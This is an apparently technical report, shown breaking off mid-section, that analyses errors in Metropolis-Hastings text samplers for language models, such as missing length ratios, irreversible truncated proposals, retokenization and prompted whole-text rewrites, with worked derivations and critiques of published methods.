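Suppose a program accepts on the reward difference alone. Every acceptance ratio is then too large by the factor |x'|/|x|, and the chain samples from

|x| · π(x)

which is the same size bias that word insertion can produce. It is also exactly what the correct rule would give if someone added β · log|x| to the reward (own derivation). If 50-token and 500-token answers each deserve half the probability, the 500-token answers get 500/550, or 91%. At β = 0.5 this amounts to a bonus of 1.15 reward points for the longer answers. A smaller β makes the bonus smaller in reward points, but the longer answers still appear ten times too often relative to the shorter ones.

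Even when all texts have the same reward, so that the faulty program accepts every proposal, it produces long texts more often than the language model does, although the model writes every ending. Suppose that the model's first token determines whether the answer will have 50 or 500 tokens, with equal chances. The chain can switch between the two lengths only when it cuts at the first position, which happens in one step out of 50 for a short answer and one out of 500 for a long one. Half of these cuts lead to the other length, so the chain stays with short answers for 100 steps on average and with long ones for 1,000. The length ratio corrects this by accepting only a tenth of the moves from short to long, which raises the average stay with short answers to 1,000 steps as well (own derivation).

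Despite these long stays, even a short run shows the error in this example. A chain that starts from a fresh sample of the model has a 50% chance of holding a long answer, and the exact rule keeps that chance at 50%. Without the length ratio, the chance rises to 81% after 128 steps (own derivation).

QAlign is sensitive to such errors because, on problems with a definite answer, it returns the final answer that occurs most often in the chain. Suppose that under the target 60% of the solutions lead to answer A and average 200 tokens, while 40% lead to B and average 400 tokens. Without the length ratio, the chain samples each solution in proportion to its target probability times its length, so B gets 57% of the samples and QAlign returns B instead of A (own derivation).

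Faria and colleagues checked their sampler on a toy summarization task with a reward that depends only on length and peaks at 7.5 tokens. They compared the distributions of rewards rather than of lengths, and this comparison cannot detect a missing length ratio if the target's lengths are distributed symmetrically around 7.5 (own derivation). Without the ratio, the sampler weights each summary by its length. Summaries of 5 and 10 tokens have the same reward, and if the target makes them equally probable, their average weight is 7.5. Every other pair of lengths equally far from 7.5 has the same average weight, so the distribution of rewards stays the same even though longer summaries become more common.

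The sampler can also avoid the length ratio by drawing the position i uniformly from 1 to a maximum length M and repeating the current text as a sample whenever i lies beyond its end. Each position then has probability 1/M in both directions, so the ratio is 1. With M = 500, the example chain switches between short and long answers at the same rate as under the exact rule. But when the current answer is short, nine in ten steps need no generation, whereas with the length ratio the sampler rejects nine in ten long answers after the model has written them (own derivation).

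### Which positions count

The ratio is correct only if |x| is the number of positions at which the program could have cut. These positions must include the end marker, because ending the text is one of the model's choices. The formulas for QUEST and QAlign do not specify whether |x| includes the end marker.

If the program never cuts at the end marker, some moves have no reverse. From a text of ten words it can cut at the tenth and keep nine, and the model may then stop at once. The new text has no tenth word, so the same cut cannot lead back. Suppose, for example, that the model always begins with "Yes" and then either stops or adds "indeed" and stops, with equal chances, and that the two answers have the same reward (own derivation). If the program counts and cuts only at words, the lengths are 1 and 2. It moves from "Yes" to "Yes indeed" with probability 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 per step, and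 back with probability 1/2. In the long run, "Yes" makes up two thirds of the samples instead of half. If the end marker is included, the lengths are 2 and 3, both moves have probability 1/3, and each answer makes up half of the samples.

A program might also cut at the end marker but omit that position when computing the ratio. The chain then samples from π(x) · |x|/(|x| − 1). The extra factor is close to 1 for a long text, but it is 2 for an answer of one token plus the end marker. Single-letter answers to a multiple-choice question would therefore appear about twice as often, relative to long explanations, as they should (own derivation).

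Counting too many positions can cause a larger error. Language-model programs usually store the prompt and the answer as one sequence, and their combined length is the easiest to read off. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for a move from 50 to 500 tokens becomes 1,050/1,500 = 0.7 instead of 0.1. The 500-token answers from the earlier example would then get 87.5% of the samples, almost the same share as if the ratio were left out (own derivation).

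Faria and colleagues found that the model often reproduces the old ending when the cut is close to the end of the text, so many accepted proposals change nothing. They suggest cutting less often at the last few tokens, which would also change the ratio. If the program excluded the last five positions, the ratio would be (|x| − 5)/(|x'| − 5), and the program would have to reject any new text in which the cut fell among the last five positions (own derivation).

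### Power sampling

Karan and Du use the same kind of proposal for a target without a reward, the power distribution p(x)^α. They let any model m write the new ending, for example the original model at a low temperature. For texts of a fixed length, the acceptance ratio is

[p(e'|u) / p(e|u)]^α · m(e|u) / m(e'|u)

If the original model p writes the endings, this simplifies to [p(e'|u)/p(e|u)]^(α − 1), as it does for independent draws from p.

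The acceptance ratio also simplifies, though less obviously, when the new ending is sampled at low temperature (own derivation). At temperature 1/α, the model raises each next-token probability to the power α and divides by c, the sum of these powers over the vocabulary. The token probabilities cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving the product of the c values along the new ending divided by the product along the old one. At each position, c is 1 if the model puts all the probability on one token and small if it spreads the probability over many. The acceptance test therefore favours endings where the model concentrates probability on few tokens at each step.

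For texts of fixed length, rewriting the ending with a model m is a proposal that is reversible with respect to m's distribution over whole texts. By the μ·π result, a chain that omits the proposal ratio therefore samples from p^(α+1) if the original model generates the endings, and from p^α times the low-temperature model's distribution if that model generates them (own derivation). For α = 4, a text twice as probable as another under p should appear 16 times as often, but it would appear 32 times as often if the original model generated the endings.

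*Scalable power sampling*, an online note, makes this mistake when summarizing Karan and Du's sampler. In its description, the original model proposes the new endings, and the acceptance ratio is a ratio of p^α alone because the normalizing constants cancel. Although those constants cancel, the proposal probabilities remain, and Karan and Du's own formula includes them.

Their toy case with four two-token texts, in which aa has probability zero and α is 2, shows how the distributions differ (own derivation).

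| | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution, p² | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| No proposal ratio, original model writes endings | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| No proposal ratio, low-temperature model writes endings | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Low-temperature sampling without a chain | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Both faulty chains sharpen too much. The low-temperature writer reduces the error in this case because it tends to write b as the first token, which partly offsets the extra sharpening.

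Karan and Du's algorithm builds the text in blocks and runs the chain on texts of a single length at each stage, so it needs no length ratio. Real answers end at different points, so whether the ratio is needed depends on how a program treats the positions after the end marker (own derivation). If the program fills them with padding and still draws cut positions from the full length, a cut in the padding leaves the answer unchanged and the position probabilities still cancel. If it removes the padding and cuts only within the answer, it needs the length ratio, and without it the chain samples in proportion to |x| · p(x)^α.

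Such a program must also compare the whole old ending with the whole new one. Suppose α is 4, the original model writes the endings, and the new ending is ten tokens shorter than the old one. If the program ignores the last ten tokens of the old ending, and each had probability 0.5, the acceptance ratio is too small by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion. Moves to longer endings would still have the correct ratio, so the chain would get stuck at long texts.

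Length also matters because the power distribution itself favours texts that end early. When the original model has two equally likely next tokens, each branch gets half the probability, so the total stays the same. Under p⁴, the two branches together have only 2 · (1/2)⁴ = 1/8 of the previous weight. Each further uncertain choice reduces the combined weight by a similar factor, while a text that has ended loses no more weight (own derivation).

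Jiang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time*, counter early stopping openly. Their sampler extends power sampling to models that answer questions about images, and its target contains a reward for length. The reward levels off for long texts, and it discounts repetition by using an effective length of

ℓ / (1 + ln(ℓ) · ρ)

where ℓ is the number of tokens and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the text repeats itself. A 500-token answer with ρ = 0.5 counts as about 122 tokens (own calculation). A missing length ratio also acts as a reward for length, but one that never levels off and counts repeated text in full.

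Jiang and colleagues state the acceptance rule with a general proposal ratio. To save computation, they rewrite only the last two steps of the model's reasoning, such as a decomposition of the question and the check that follows it. If the program draws the cut uniformly from the tokens in those two steps, the ratio must include the token counts of their old and new versions, not of the whole texts. With 40 tokens in one version and 200 in the other, omitting this factor would make the longer version five times too frequent relative to the shorter one (own derivation).

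### Cutting where the model is uncertain

When cut positions are chosen uniformly, many fall where the model has little choice. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) also try cutting more often where the model is uncertain. Their target is the language model's distribution restricted to texts that obey a formal grammar, such as valid test files for the database program SQLite. Sampling whole texts and discarding the invalid ones is wasteful, since only 2 of 500 files written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were valid.

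The usual alternative is grammar-constrained decoding, which at each token blocks every choice that would make a valid text impossible and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Every text it produces is valid, but the texts occur with the wrong frequencies. For example, if the only permitted token had probability 0.01 before rescaling, the decoder writes it with certainty, which makes the text's probability 100 times too high at that point.

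Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues let this decoder write the new endings and correct the frequencies with an acceptance test. Let C(x) be the product, over the whole text, of the probability that the model gave to permitted tokens before rescaling. The acceptance ratio is then

[C(x') / C(x)] · [s(i|x') / s(i|x)]

where s(i|x) is the chance of cutting x at position i (own derivation). They test three ways of choosing the cut. "Restart" always cuts at the beginning, so the second factor is 1. "Uniform" picks any position from before the first token to after the last, so the second factor is (|x| + 1)/(|x'| + 1), with |x| here leaving out the end marker. "Priority" picks position i with probability proportional to the perplexity of the model's prediction at that point, which is roughly the number of next tokens among which it hesitates.

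For the third method, the position factor turns out to be simpler than one might expect (own derivation). The prediction at the cut depends only on the tokens before it, which x and x' share, so its perplexity is the same in both texts. But the program must divide by the sum of the perplexities at all positions, and the new ending changes that sum. Writing S(x) for the sum, the position factor is

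s(i|x') / s(i|x) = S(x) / S(x')

If every perplexity were 1, S(x) would be the number of positions and the factor would again be the length ratio. Omitting the factor makes the chain sample from S(x) · π(x), which favours texts that are long or contain many uncertain choices. Suppose two texts each have 20 positions, with a perplexity of 10 at five positions in the first text and two in the second, and 1 everywhere else. The sums are 65 and 38, so the first text would appear 1.7 times too often relative to the second. Computing S(x') takes no extra run of the model if the program keeps the predictions it made while writing the new ending.

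The simplification fails if the program weights positions by how improbable the actual next token was, as in the earlier example of a sampler that favours low-probability words. That token is part of the rewritten ending, so it usually differs between x and x', and S(x)/S(x') is then only part of the position factor.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues state the full Metropolis-Hastings rule, which requires the position factor. Their appendix proves convergence for any way of choosing cuts that can select the beginning, but treats the proposal probability as a single quantity and gives no formula for the position factor. They also prove that the distance from the target never increases from one step to the next. The proof holds for any Markov chain and its own stationary distribution (own derivation), so a program that omitted S(x)/S(x') would approach the wrong distribution just as steadily.

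They measured how far the samples were from the target by Kullback-Leibler divergence, using 100 runs of each method. The table below gives the factors (geometric means) by which ten steps reduced the divergence on the benchmark problems, relative to plain grammar-constrained decoding. The last column gives the share of SQLite's code branches that a bug-finding program reached within an hour, starting from 100 files generated by each method. It reached 28.26% with files from grammar-constrained decoding.

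| Choice of cut | Reduction in divergence | SQLite branches reached |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 5.07 | 32.36% |
| Priority | 2.42 | 33.70% |
| Uniform | 2.11 | 32.93% |

Restart came closest to the target even though it keeps nothing from the current text. This is plausible for such short runs, because the other two methods seldom change the beginning of a text.

However, the divergence is a weak test of whether the acceptance rule is right (own derivation). Its estimate uses only the sampled texts and the model's probabilities for them. If all 100 samples are different, the estimate is the average of −ln p(x), minus ln 100, up to a constant shared by all methods. More probable texts get a better score, so a chain that sampled from p² could beat one that sampled exactly from p. The sample frequencies are informative for problems with only a few likely answers, but long SQLite files will rarely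 repeat.

On those files, the methods with higher divergence reached more branches, although the differences were small. Priority was highest on both measures. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that Priority is better at exploring variants of the same output. A missing factor S(x)/S(x') would favour files with many uncertain choices and could also produce this pattern, but so could differences in how fast the chains converge.

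### Estimating the probability of rare texts

Physicists have long used a similar proposal, called transition path sampling, to study rare events such as phase transitions. It cuts a simulated trajectory at some moment and simulates a new continuation. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) apply the method to text and describe Karan and Du's sampler as directly analogous. They want to know how often a model produces very unusual text, such as a very hard-to-read passage from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. Such passages may take too long to appear in ordinary samples.

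Their target is p(x) · exp(−λφ(x)), where φ measures the property of interest and λ sets how strongly the target favors extreme values of φ. This is the reward-tilted distribution with −λφ(x) in place of r(x)/β. If φ is the logarithm of the text's own probability, the target becomes p(x)^(1 − λ), so λ = −3 gives the power distribution with α = 4 (own derivation). They run chains for several values of λ, then combine the samples using weights that undo the tilting to estimate the event's probability under the original model.

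Dorman and colleagues allow the new text to differ in length from the old one, so with uniform cuts an exact rule needs the length ratio. In their application, omitting it would do more than make the samples too long. The weights that undo the tilting depend only on φ, so they would leave the extra factor |x| in place, and the estimate would converge to

(true probability) · (average length of texts with the rare property) / (average length of all texts)

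If hard-to-read passages were three times as long as the average text, the study would report them as three times as common as they are (own derivation). Running the chains for longer would not help, because the estimate would still converge to the wrong value. If a property is common enough to count in ordinary samples, comparing its frequency there with the chains' estimate would reveal the error.

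## Proposals that cannot be reversed

Some samplers can propose a change from x to x' but cannot propose the change back. The reverse probability q(x|x') is then zero, which makes the acceptance ratio zero, so the correct rule always rejects the change.

When a proposal cannot be reversed, the usual cause is a shortened list of candidate tokens. Many text samplers leave out improbable tokens to avoid nonsense or save computation. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9. Other programs pre-select candidates with a model that needs less computation. If the current token is not on the list, the sampler can propose replacing it but cannot propose changing back.

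### A token outside the list

Suppose a text has a single position and three possible tokens, A, B and C, with target probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sampler proposes A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, and never proposes C. The distribution it reaches depends on the acceptance rule and, under the correct rule, also on the starting token (own derivation).

| Acceptance rule | Start at A or B | Start at C |
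|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | leaves C at once and for good |
| Target ratio only | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | leaves C at once and for good |
| Full rule | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | stays at C forever |

None of these chains samples from the target. The full rule keeps π stationary, so if the starting token is drawn from π, the chain has distribution π at every later step. But the chain never moves between C and the other two tokens, so it also preserves any other split of probability between C and the pair. Although detailed balance still holds, the chain cannot get from every text to every other. A sampler therefore needs proposals that can reach every text, as well as a correct ratio.

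In a longer text, the list for each position depends on the tokens around it. Under the full rule, a token outside its list stays fixed until a nearby change puts it back on the list. Even when every token is on its list, the lists can divide the texts into groups that the sampler cannot move between. Suppose the nucleus contains "York" and "Jersey" after "New", only "Angeles" after "Los", only "New" before "York" or "Jersey", and only "Los" before "Angeles". A sampler that changes one word at a time can then move between "New York" and "New Jersey", but not between either of these and "Los Angeles". In general, the full rule samples from π restricted to the texts that the chain can reach from its start by reversible moves (own derivation).

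Suffix resampling cannot free a fixed token this way. When an autoregressive model generates the suffixes, the list for a token depends only on the tokens before it, and the sampler can't change those without also replacing the token. The text therefore stays the same up to and including its last excluded token. With a nucleus boundary of 0.95, a 100-token sample from the untruncated model contains up to five excluded tokens on average, so much of it may never change. If the truncated model generates the starting text, this problem does not arise, and the chain samples from π restricted to texts that the truncated model can generate (own derivation).

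### CGMH's candidate lists

Miao and colleagues use a candidate list because an exact replacement step would score the whole sentence once for every word in a dictionary of 30,000 or 50,000 words. Their pre-selector uses a forward language model to compute the probability of the sentence up to and including the candidate word, and a backward model to compute the probability of the candidate and everything after it. The whole sentence can't be more probable than either part, so the program discards candidates when the smaller of these two probabilities is low. It then draws from the remaining words in proportion to π.

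The paper claims that replacements always have an acceptance ratio of 1. The pre-selector chooses its list of candidate words using only the other words in the sentence, so the list is the same before and after a replacement. If the old word is on the list, both proposal probabilities contain the same normalizing sum and the ratio is 1. If it is not, the sampler cannot propose the old word again, so the ratio is 0 (own derivation). The paper's formula has an approximate equality just before the 1, with no mention of this case.

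The reported acceptance rate of 100% means that the program either never selected a word outside its list or made replacements that it could not reverse. The second seems more likely, because the chains started from questions posted on Quora, and some of those must contain words to which a language model assigns low probability.

Adding the current word to the list would not solve the problem (own derivation). After the replacement, the current word would be the new one, so the program would add that instead and the old word would still be missing.

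Miao and colleagues also state that the chain can still reach every sentence under this restriction, because insertions and deletions connect any two sentences. This holds if an insertion can place any word. However, the program fills the inserted placeholder with the same formula that it uses for replacements, and scoring the full dictionary would take as much computation there. If the program pre-selects candidates for insertions too, a word that is not pre-selected in any context can never enter a sentence. Under the exact rule, the sampler also could not delete such a word from the starting sentence. Words that are pre-selected in at least some contexts are less of a problem, because the sampler can insert them there and change the neighbouring words later (own derivation).

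Irreversible moves are useful when CGMH corrects errors in learners' sentences. Miao and colleagues add candidates that are spelled like the current word or share its root. The candidates for "recieve" can then include "receive", but if all candidates are correctly spelled words, "recieve" is never a candidate for "receive". An exact sampler would have to reject the correction because it could not propose the reverse move. A program that accepts every replacement makes the correction and never reverses it, but it no longer samples from π.

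### Truncation compared with low temperature

Lowering the temperature also makes improbable proposals rarer, but it does not exclude any of them. At temperature T, the sampler proposes each token with probability proportional to m^(1/T), where m is the masked model's probability for it. The table applies this to the three-token example, assuming the masked model's probabilities equal the target's (own derivation).

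| Proposals | Chance of proposing C | Average stay at C |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 steps |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.022 | 5.1 steps |
| Temperature 0.25 | 0.0007 | 153 steps |
| Only A and B | 0 | forever |

With the full acceptance rule, the chain samples from the target at all three temperatures. At low temperature it seldom visits C but stays there long when it does, so a short run can look much like a run with a truncated list.

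Goyal and colleagues tried both kinds of proposal. The table compares their German-to-English results using the full vocabulary, given earlier in this report, with those using a nucleus boundary of 0.90.

| | No test, full vocabulary | No test, 0.90 | Metropolis-Hastings, full vocabulary | Metropolis-Hastings, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 9.03 | 23.25 | 24.74 | 27.35 |
| Average energy | 31.12 | 18.57 | 11.13 | 9.95 |
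| Share of steps that changed the text | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

If both Metropolis-Hastings chains had converged to the same target, their average energies would be equal, because the proposals affect only how fast a correct chain converges. The energy was lower with truncated proposals, so at least one chain had not converged, or the short lists confined the chain to more probable texts (own derivation). Lower temperatures also slightly improved the translations from Metropolis-Hastings. Lowering the temperature excludes no text, so slow convergence probably explains part of the difference.

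Lowering the temperature also made the sampler move less. When BERT generated sentences freely and accepted every proposal, the share of steps that changed the text fell from 0.82 at temperature 1.2 to 0.09 at temperature 0.5. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the good results at low temperature come from samplers that hardly explore.

The paper assumes that its chains can reach every text because a masked model is very unlikely to give any text a probability of zero. This argument works for any positive temperature, but nucleus sampling gives probability zero to every token outside the nucleus. The paper doesn't specify how the acceptance test treats an old token outside the nucleus. An easy mistake is to draw the new token from the nucleus but take both tokens' probabilities from the full distribution. The ratio of proposal probabilities is still correct when both tokens are in the nucleus,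 because truncation scales both probabilities by the same factor. When the old token is outside, the computed ratio is positive instead of zero, so the chain can leave that token without being able to return (own derivation).

### Mixing in untruncated proposals

A simple remedy is to draw a small share ε of the proposals from the full distribution (own derivation). The proposal probability of a token is then

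(1 − ε) · (its probability on the truncated list) + ε · (its probability under the full model)

and the acceptance ratio must use this mixture in both directions. In the three-token example with ε = 0.1, the sampler proposes A, B and C with probabilities 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. It accepts one in eleven moves out of C, stays there for 11 steps on average, and samples from the target. With ε = 0.01 the average stay is 111 steps, so a very small share makes the chain correct but slow.

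If the program drew proposals from the mixture but still used the truncated probabilities in the ratio, the result could be worse than without the mixture. An occasional draw from the full model would propose C, and the ratio for that move would have a zero in the denominator. A program that treats this ratio as infinite would accept the move. The ratio for leaving C would still be zero, so every chain would eventually reach C and stay there.

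The program can also record whether it drew a proposal from the short list or the full model, and use only that procedure's probabilities, as described earlier. It then rejects every short-list proposal to leave C but accepts those from the full model. In this example, the chain leaves C exactly as often as with the mixture formula.

The remedy adds almost no computation with a masked model, which already computes a probability for every token. For CGMH, drawing from the exact full distribution would require the computation that the pre-selector avoids. But the occasional proposals can come from any distribution that gives every word a positive probability, such as the forward language model's prediction, which the pre-selector already computes. The program would still automatically accept a replacement from the short list if the old word is also on the list, and reject it otherwise. It would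 run an ordinary acceptance test on words from the forward model.

Mixing makes every text reachable only if the intermediate texts have positive probability under the target, and the chain can still be slow to reach them. A chain that changes one word at a time must still pass through something like "New Angeles" to get from "New York" to "Los Angeles".

### Text that changes its tokens

Even without truncation, a sampler can also make proposals it cannot reverse if it converts its edited tokens to text and then retokenizes that text. Programs do this, for example, when a reward model uses a different tokenizer or when an interface returns only text.

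A tokenizer splits a given string in one fixed way, called the canonical tokenization, but other sequences of tokens can spell the same string. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits "thx" into "th" and "x" but has a single token for "the". Suppose a sampler replaces "x" with "e" and then retokenizes the text, which turns "th" and "e" into the single token "the". Replacing that token with one other token can't restore the pair "th" and "x", so the reverse probability is zero. If the program computed the ratio before retokenizing, it would find a positive reverse probability and might accept the move (own derivation). Retokenizing can also increase the number of tokens, as when "Th" and "inging" become "T", "hing" and "ing".

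One exact solution is never to retokenize, so that the chain moves between token sequences and each text appears with the total probability of all its tokenizations. The other is to retokenize every proposal and reject it if the tokens change. This restricts the target to canonical sequences, and every remaining move can be reversed (own derivation).

Keeping non-canonical sequences may worsen later proposals, because language models are normally trained only on canonical ones. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B correctly repeated more than 90% of words with non-canonical tokenizations, both with and without instruction training. But neither version did better than chance at telling such a word from a real misspelling. The version without instruction training often continued these inputs with nonsense, apparently imitating the supposed errors.

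The share of proposals that the test would reject depends on the text. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, measured how often models' German outputs were non-canonical. They found rates of 5–19% for translating, spell-checking and rephrasing short texts, and 22% and 29% for two models that solved school mathematics problems. Rates are higher when models write freely without a prompt. Vieira and colleagues' results imply that only about 38% of the texts from Llama-3.1-8B are canonical (own calculation from the reported change in log-loss). Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, found that the canonical share falls as texts get longer, and that most non-canonical texts were code or not in English.

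Chatzi and colleagues prove that, for the three most common tokenization methods, adding tokens to a non-canonical sequence never makes it canonical. A suffix sampler can therefore stop generating a new ending as soon as the sequence becomes non-canonical. It could also block every token that would make the sequence non-canonical. The acceptance ratio would then need the same correction as for grammar-constrained decoding, which uses the total probability of the permitted tokens at each step, multiplied across the steps of the new ending and of the old one (own derivation).

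The theorem has exceptions in practice because tokenizers first split text at spaces and punctuation. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes two line breaks as two tokens when a word follows them, but as one token at the end of a text. If a suffix sampler cuts just before that word and sends the beginning to a model as plain text, the model receives different tokens from those the sampler stored. Its probabilities for the new ending are therefore not conditioned on the stored tokens (own derivation).

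Retokenizing also affects the length ratio. Chatzi and colleagues show two outputs of Qwen2.5-7B that contain the same German sentence, one in 26 tokens and the other in 28. Such differences reached about 15% in their German experiments. The ratio must use the length of the sequence from which the sampler will draw its next cut, not the number of tokens the model generated (own derivation).

### The probability of a text and of its tokens

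If the target is a distribution over texts, the probability of one tokenization may be lower than the probability of the text. The language model's probability for a text is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations, which Geh and colleagues prove is infeasible to compute in general. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) describes how to estimate this sum with importance sampling, which draws some tokenizations and weights each according to how likely it was to be drawn.

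For most strings that Geh and colleagues examined, the canonical tokenization held nearly all the probability, but there were exceptions. For "Hypnopaturist", it held only 0.0004 of the total, and another tokenization held 0.9948. A sampler that used the canonical probability would visit this word 1/2,500 as often as it should, relative to a word whose canonical tokenization holds all the probability (own calculation).

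In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) report that summing over tokenizations usually changes the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, and by up to 2% for text with long, complex words or text unlike the training data. But acceptance ratios depend on absolute differences in log-likelihood, which can be large. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia, the gap was 0.005 bits per character in sequences of 800 tokens. At four characters per token, that is 16 bits, or a factor of about 65,000 in the probability of the whole sequence (own calculation). A one-word edit leaves most of this gap unchanged, so the gap nearly cancels in the acceptance ratio, but it may not cancel when the sampler rewrites most of the text.

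## Whole-text rewrites by a prompted language model

A program can also prompt a language model to rewrite the whole text, with an instruction such as "paraphrase this sentence". The rewrite can change wording, order and length in one step. But its proposal ratio is harder to compute than for any other edit, and published samplers replace the ratio, assume it equals 1, or leave it out.

### Why the ratio is hard to compute

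Computing the reverse probability q(x|x') requires a separate run of the model to score x as a rewrite of x'. An interface that returns only text does not allow this. One that also reports the probabilities of generated tokens provides only the forward probability q(x'|x), because the model never generated x from x'.

Models that reason before they answer make this harder. If the model first writes some reasoning z, with probability h(z|x), and then the new text, the proposal probability is a sum over everything it might have written first:

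q(x'|x) = Σ h(z|x) · q(x'|x, z)

*Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses a prompt of this kind to rewrite mathematics problems. The prompt asks for private reasoning of under 50 words, then the letter of one of five rewriting strategies, then the new problem. The sum therefore runs over five letters and an astronomical number of short reasoning texts. The program has only the term for the reasoning it received. To use that term alone, it would need matching reasoning for the reverse move (see the section on corrections).

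When the program can compute both probabilities, the acceptance rule is correct, but an instruction that pushes text in one direction still makes a poor proposal because the reverse probability may be tiny. Suppose the instruction is to make a 30-token text more formal. The model gives each token of the formal version a probability of 0.5, but given the formal version and the same instruction, it gives each token of the casual original only 0.1. The proposal ratio is then (0.1/0.5)³⁰, or about 10⁻²¹. If the language model assigns both versions the same probability and β is 0.5, the formal version would need a reward about 24 points higher to be certain of acceptance (own derivation).

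### Using the chance of no change as the reverse probability

In *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation*, Forristal and colleagues run the rewriting model, Flan-T5-XXL, themselves, so they could compute the exact ratio. They state the full rule, but in their experiments they replace the reverse probability q(x|x') with q(x|x), the chance that the model returns the current text unchanged:

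a(x'|x) = min(1, π(x') · q(x|x) / (π(x) · q(x'|x)))

Forristal and colleagues changed the numerator because Flan-T5 often returned its input unchanged, which slowed the chain. With the new numerator, the sampler more readily accepts proposals that change the text when the model is likely to copy. The model still draws its proposals as before, so the change does not make copying rarer. Forristal and colleagues call the rule approximate and acknowledge that the usual guarantees would need a proof of detailed balance or something similar.

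The distribution the chain samples from depends on how often the acceptance ratio reaches the cap of 1. Consider two texts, A and B, with target probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 (own derivation). From A, the model copies A with probability 0.8 and writes B with probability 0.2. From B, it copies B with probability 0.9 and writes A with probability 0.1. The ratio is (0.25/0.75) · (0.8/0.2) = 1.33 for the move from A to B and 3 · (0.9/0.1) = 27 for the move back. Both exceed 1, so the sampler accepts every rewrite. The chain therefore follows the rewriter's own distribution and spends a third of its time at A instead of three quarters. It would reach the same distribution for any target that makes B between a quarter and nine times as probable as A.

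If neither direction reaches the cap, the probability of the edit cancels. Once the chain has distribution ν, it moves from x to x' with frequency

ν(x) · q(x'|x) · π(x')q(x|x) / (π(x)q(x'|x)) = ν(x) · π(x') · q(x|x) / π(x)

Setting this equal to the frequency of the reverse move gives

ν(x) ∝ π(x)² / q(x|x)

so the chain counts the target twice and favours texts that the model is unlikely to copy (own derivation). With target probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and copying probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the first text gets 82% of the samples.

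The second case must be rare for a model that likes to copy. Under the exact rule, the acceptance ratios for a move and its reverse multiply to 1. Under the modified rule, their product is

q(x|x) · q(x'|x') / (q(x'|x) · q(x|x'))

which is above 1 whenever the model is more likely to copy each text than to turn it into the other. At least one of the two directions is then always accepted (own derivation). When one direction reaches the cap and the other does not, the long-run distribution generally has no simple formula.

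A model can easily be much more likely to copy a sentence than to make any particular edit, because a sentence has so many possible paraphrases. Suppose the model copies a sentence with probability 0.3 and writes one particular paraphrase with probability 10⁻⁶. The sampler then always accepts that paraphrase unless it is more than 300,000 times less probable than the current sentence under the target distribution (own derivation).

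The target still influences acceptance only if it distinguishes strongly enough between texts. In their style-transfer experiments, Forristal and colleagues usually multiply the logarithm of a style classifier's probability by 20. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the target drops by a factor of about 130,000, and the sampler in the example still accepts. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the target by a factor of about 10¹⁹, and the sampler almost certainly rejects (own calculation). The modified rule can therefore reject texts that clearly fail to match the style while ignoring moderate differences.

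Forristal and colleagues also tested the sampler on a target from which they could draw exact samples. The target was the distribution over outputs of the language model LLaMA-7B when prompted to paraphrase one 13-token sentence. They ran 100 chains of 10 proposals each and compared the last text of each chain with 1,000 exact samples. They compared only the energy, which here is the negative logarithm of LLaMA's probability for the text. The sampler's average energy was closer to that of the exact samples than was the average energy of the one-token sampler from *Mix and Match*, which ran for 130 steps per chain and so needed 13 times as many runs of LLaMA.

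This is evidence that rewriting whole sentences reaches plausible paraphrases faster. It is weak evidence about the acceptance rule, because texts with the same energy can occur in any proportions. If LLaMA gave 1,000 paraphrases the same probability, a sampler that always returned one of them would match the energies (own derivation). The *Mix and Match* sampler also cannot change the number of tokens, so no run, however long, could have matched the target. A run with the true reverse probability and a run that accepted every rewrite would have shown what the modified rule changed.

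For the style-transfer tasks, the program runs ten chains and outputs the text with the lowest energy. A simpler baseline draws independent rewrites from Flan-T5 and uses the same energy to pick the best one. Each score below is the outputs' mean similarity to a reference, where an output counts as zero if it is not fluent or has the wrong style.

| Task | Chains | Independent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
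| Modern to Shakespearean | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Shakespearean to modern | 0.320 | 0.329 |
| Informal to formal | 0.504 | 0.408 |
| Formal to informal | 0.382 | 0.385 |

The chains did better in the directions that are harder for the model. But for the Shakespeare tasks they made 200 proposals per sentence, while the baseline drew 10 rewrites. The comparison is fairer for formality, where both numbers were 100 (own calculation). Both comparisons test how well the methods search for the best text, not how well they sample.

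### Assuming symmetry from the wording of a prompt

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs*, try to get answers with an exact number of words from models whose probabilities they cannot see. Their target is f(x) · p(x), where f(x) is 1 divided by how many words the text is over or under the required length. They have the model score the quality of the old and new answers, and use the ratio of the scores in place of p(x')/p(x).

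One sampler avoids computing the proposal ratio by using a rewriting prompt designed not to depend on which answer came first. The prompt shows the language model the previous answer and asks for a new one based on it. The sampler's designers argue that the two answers are interchangeable in this prompt, so they treat the proposal as symmetric and accept or reject the new answer using only the ratio of target probabilities.

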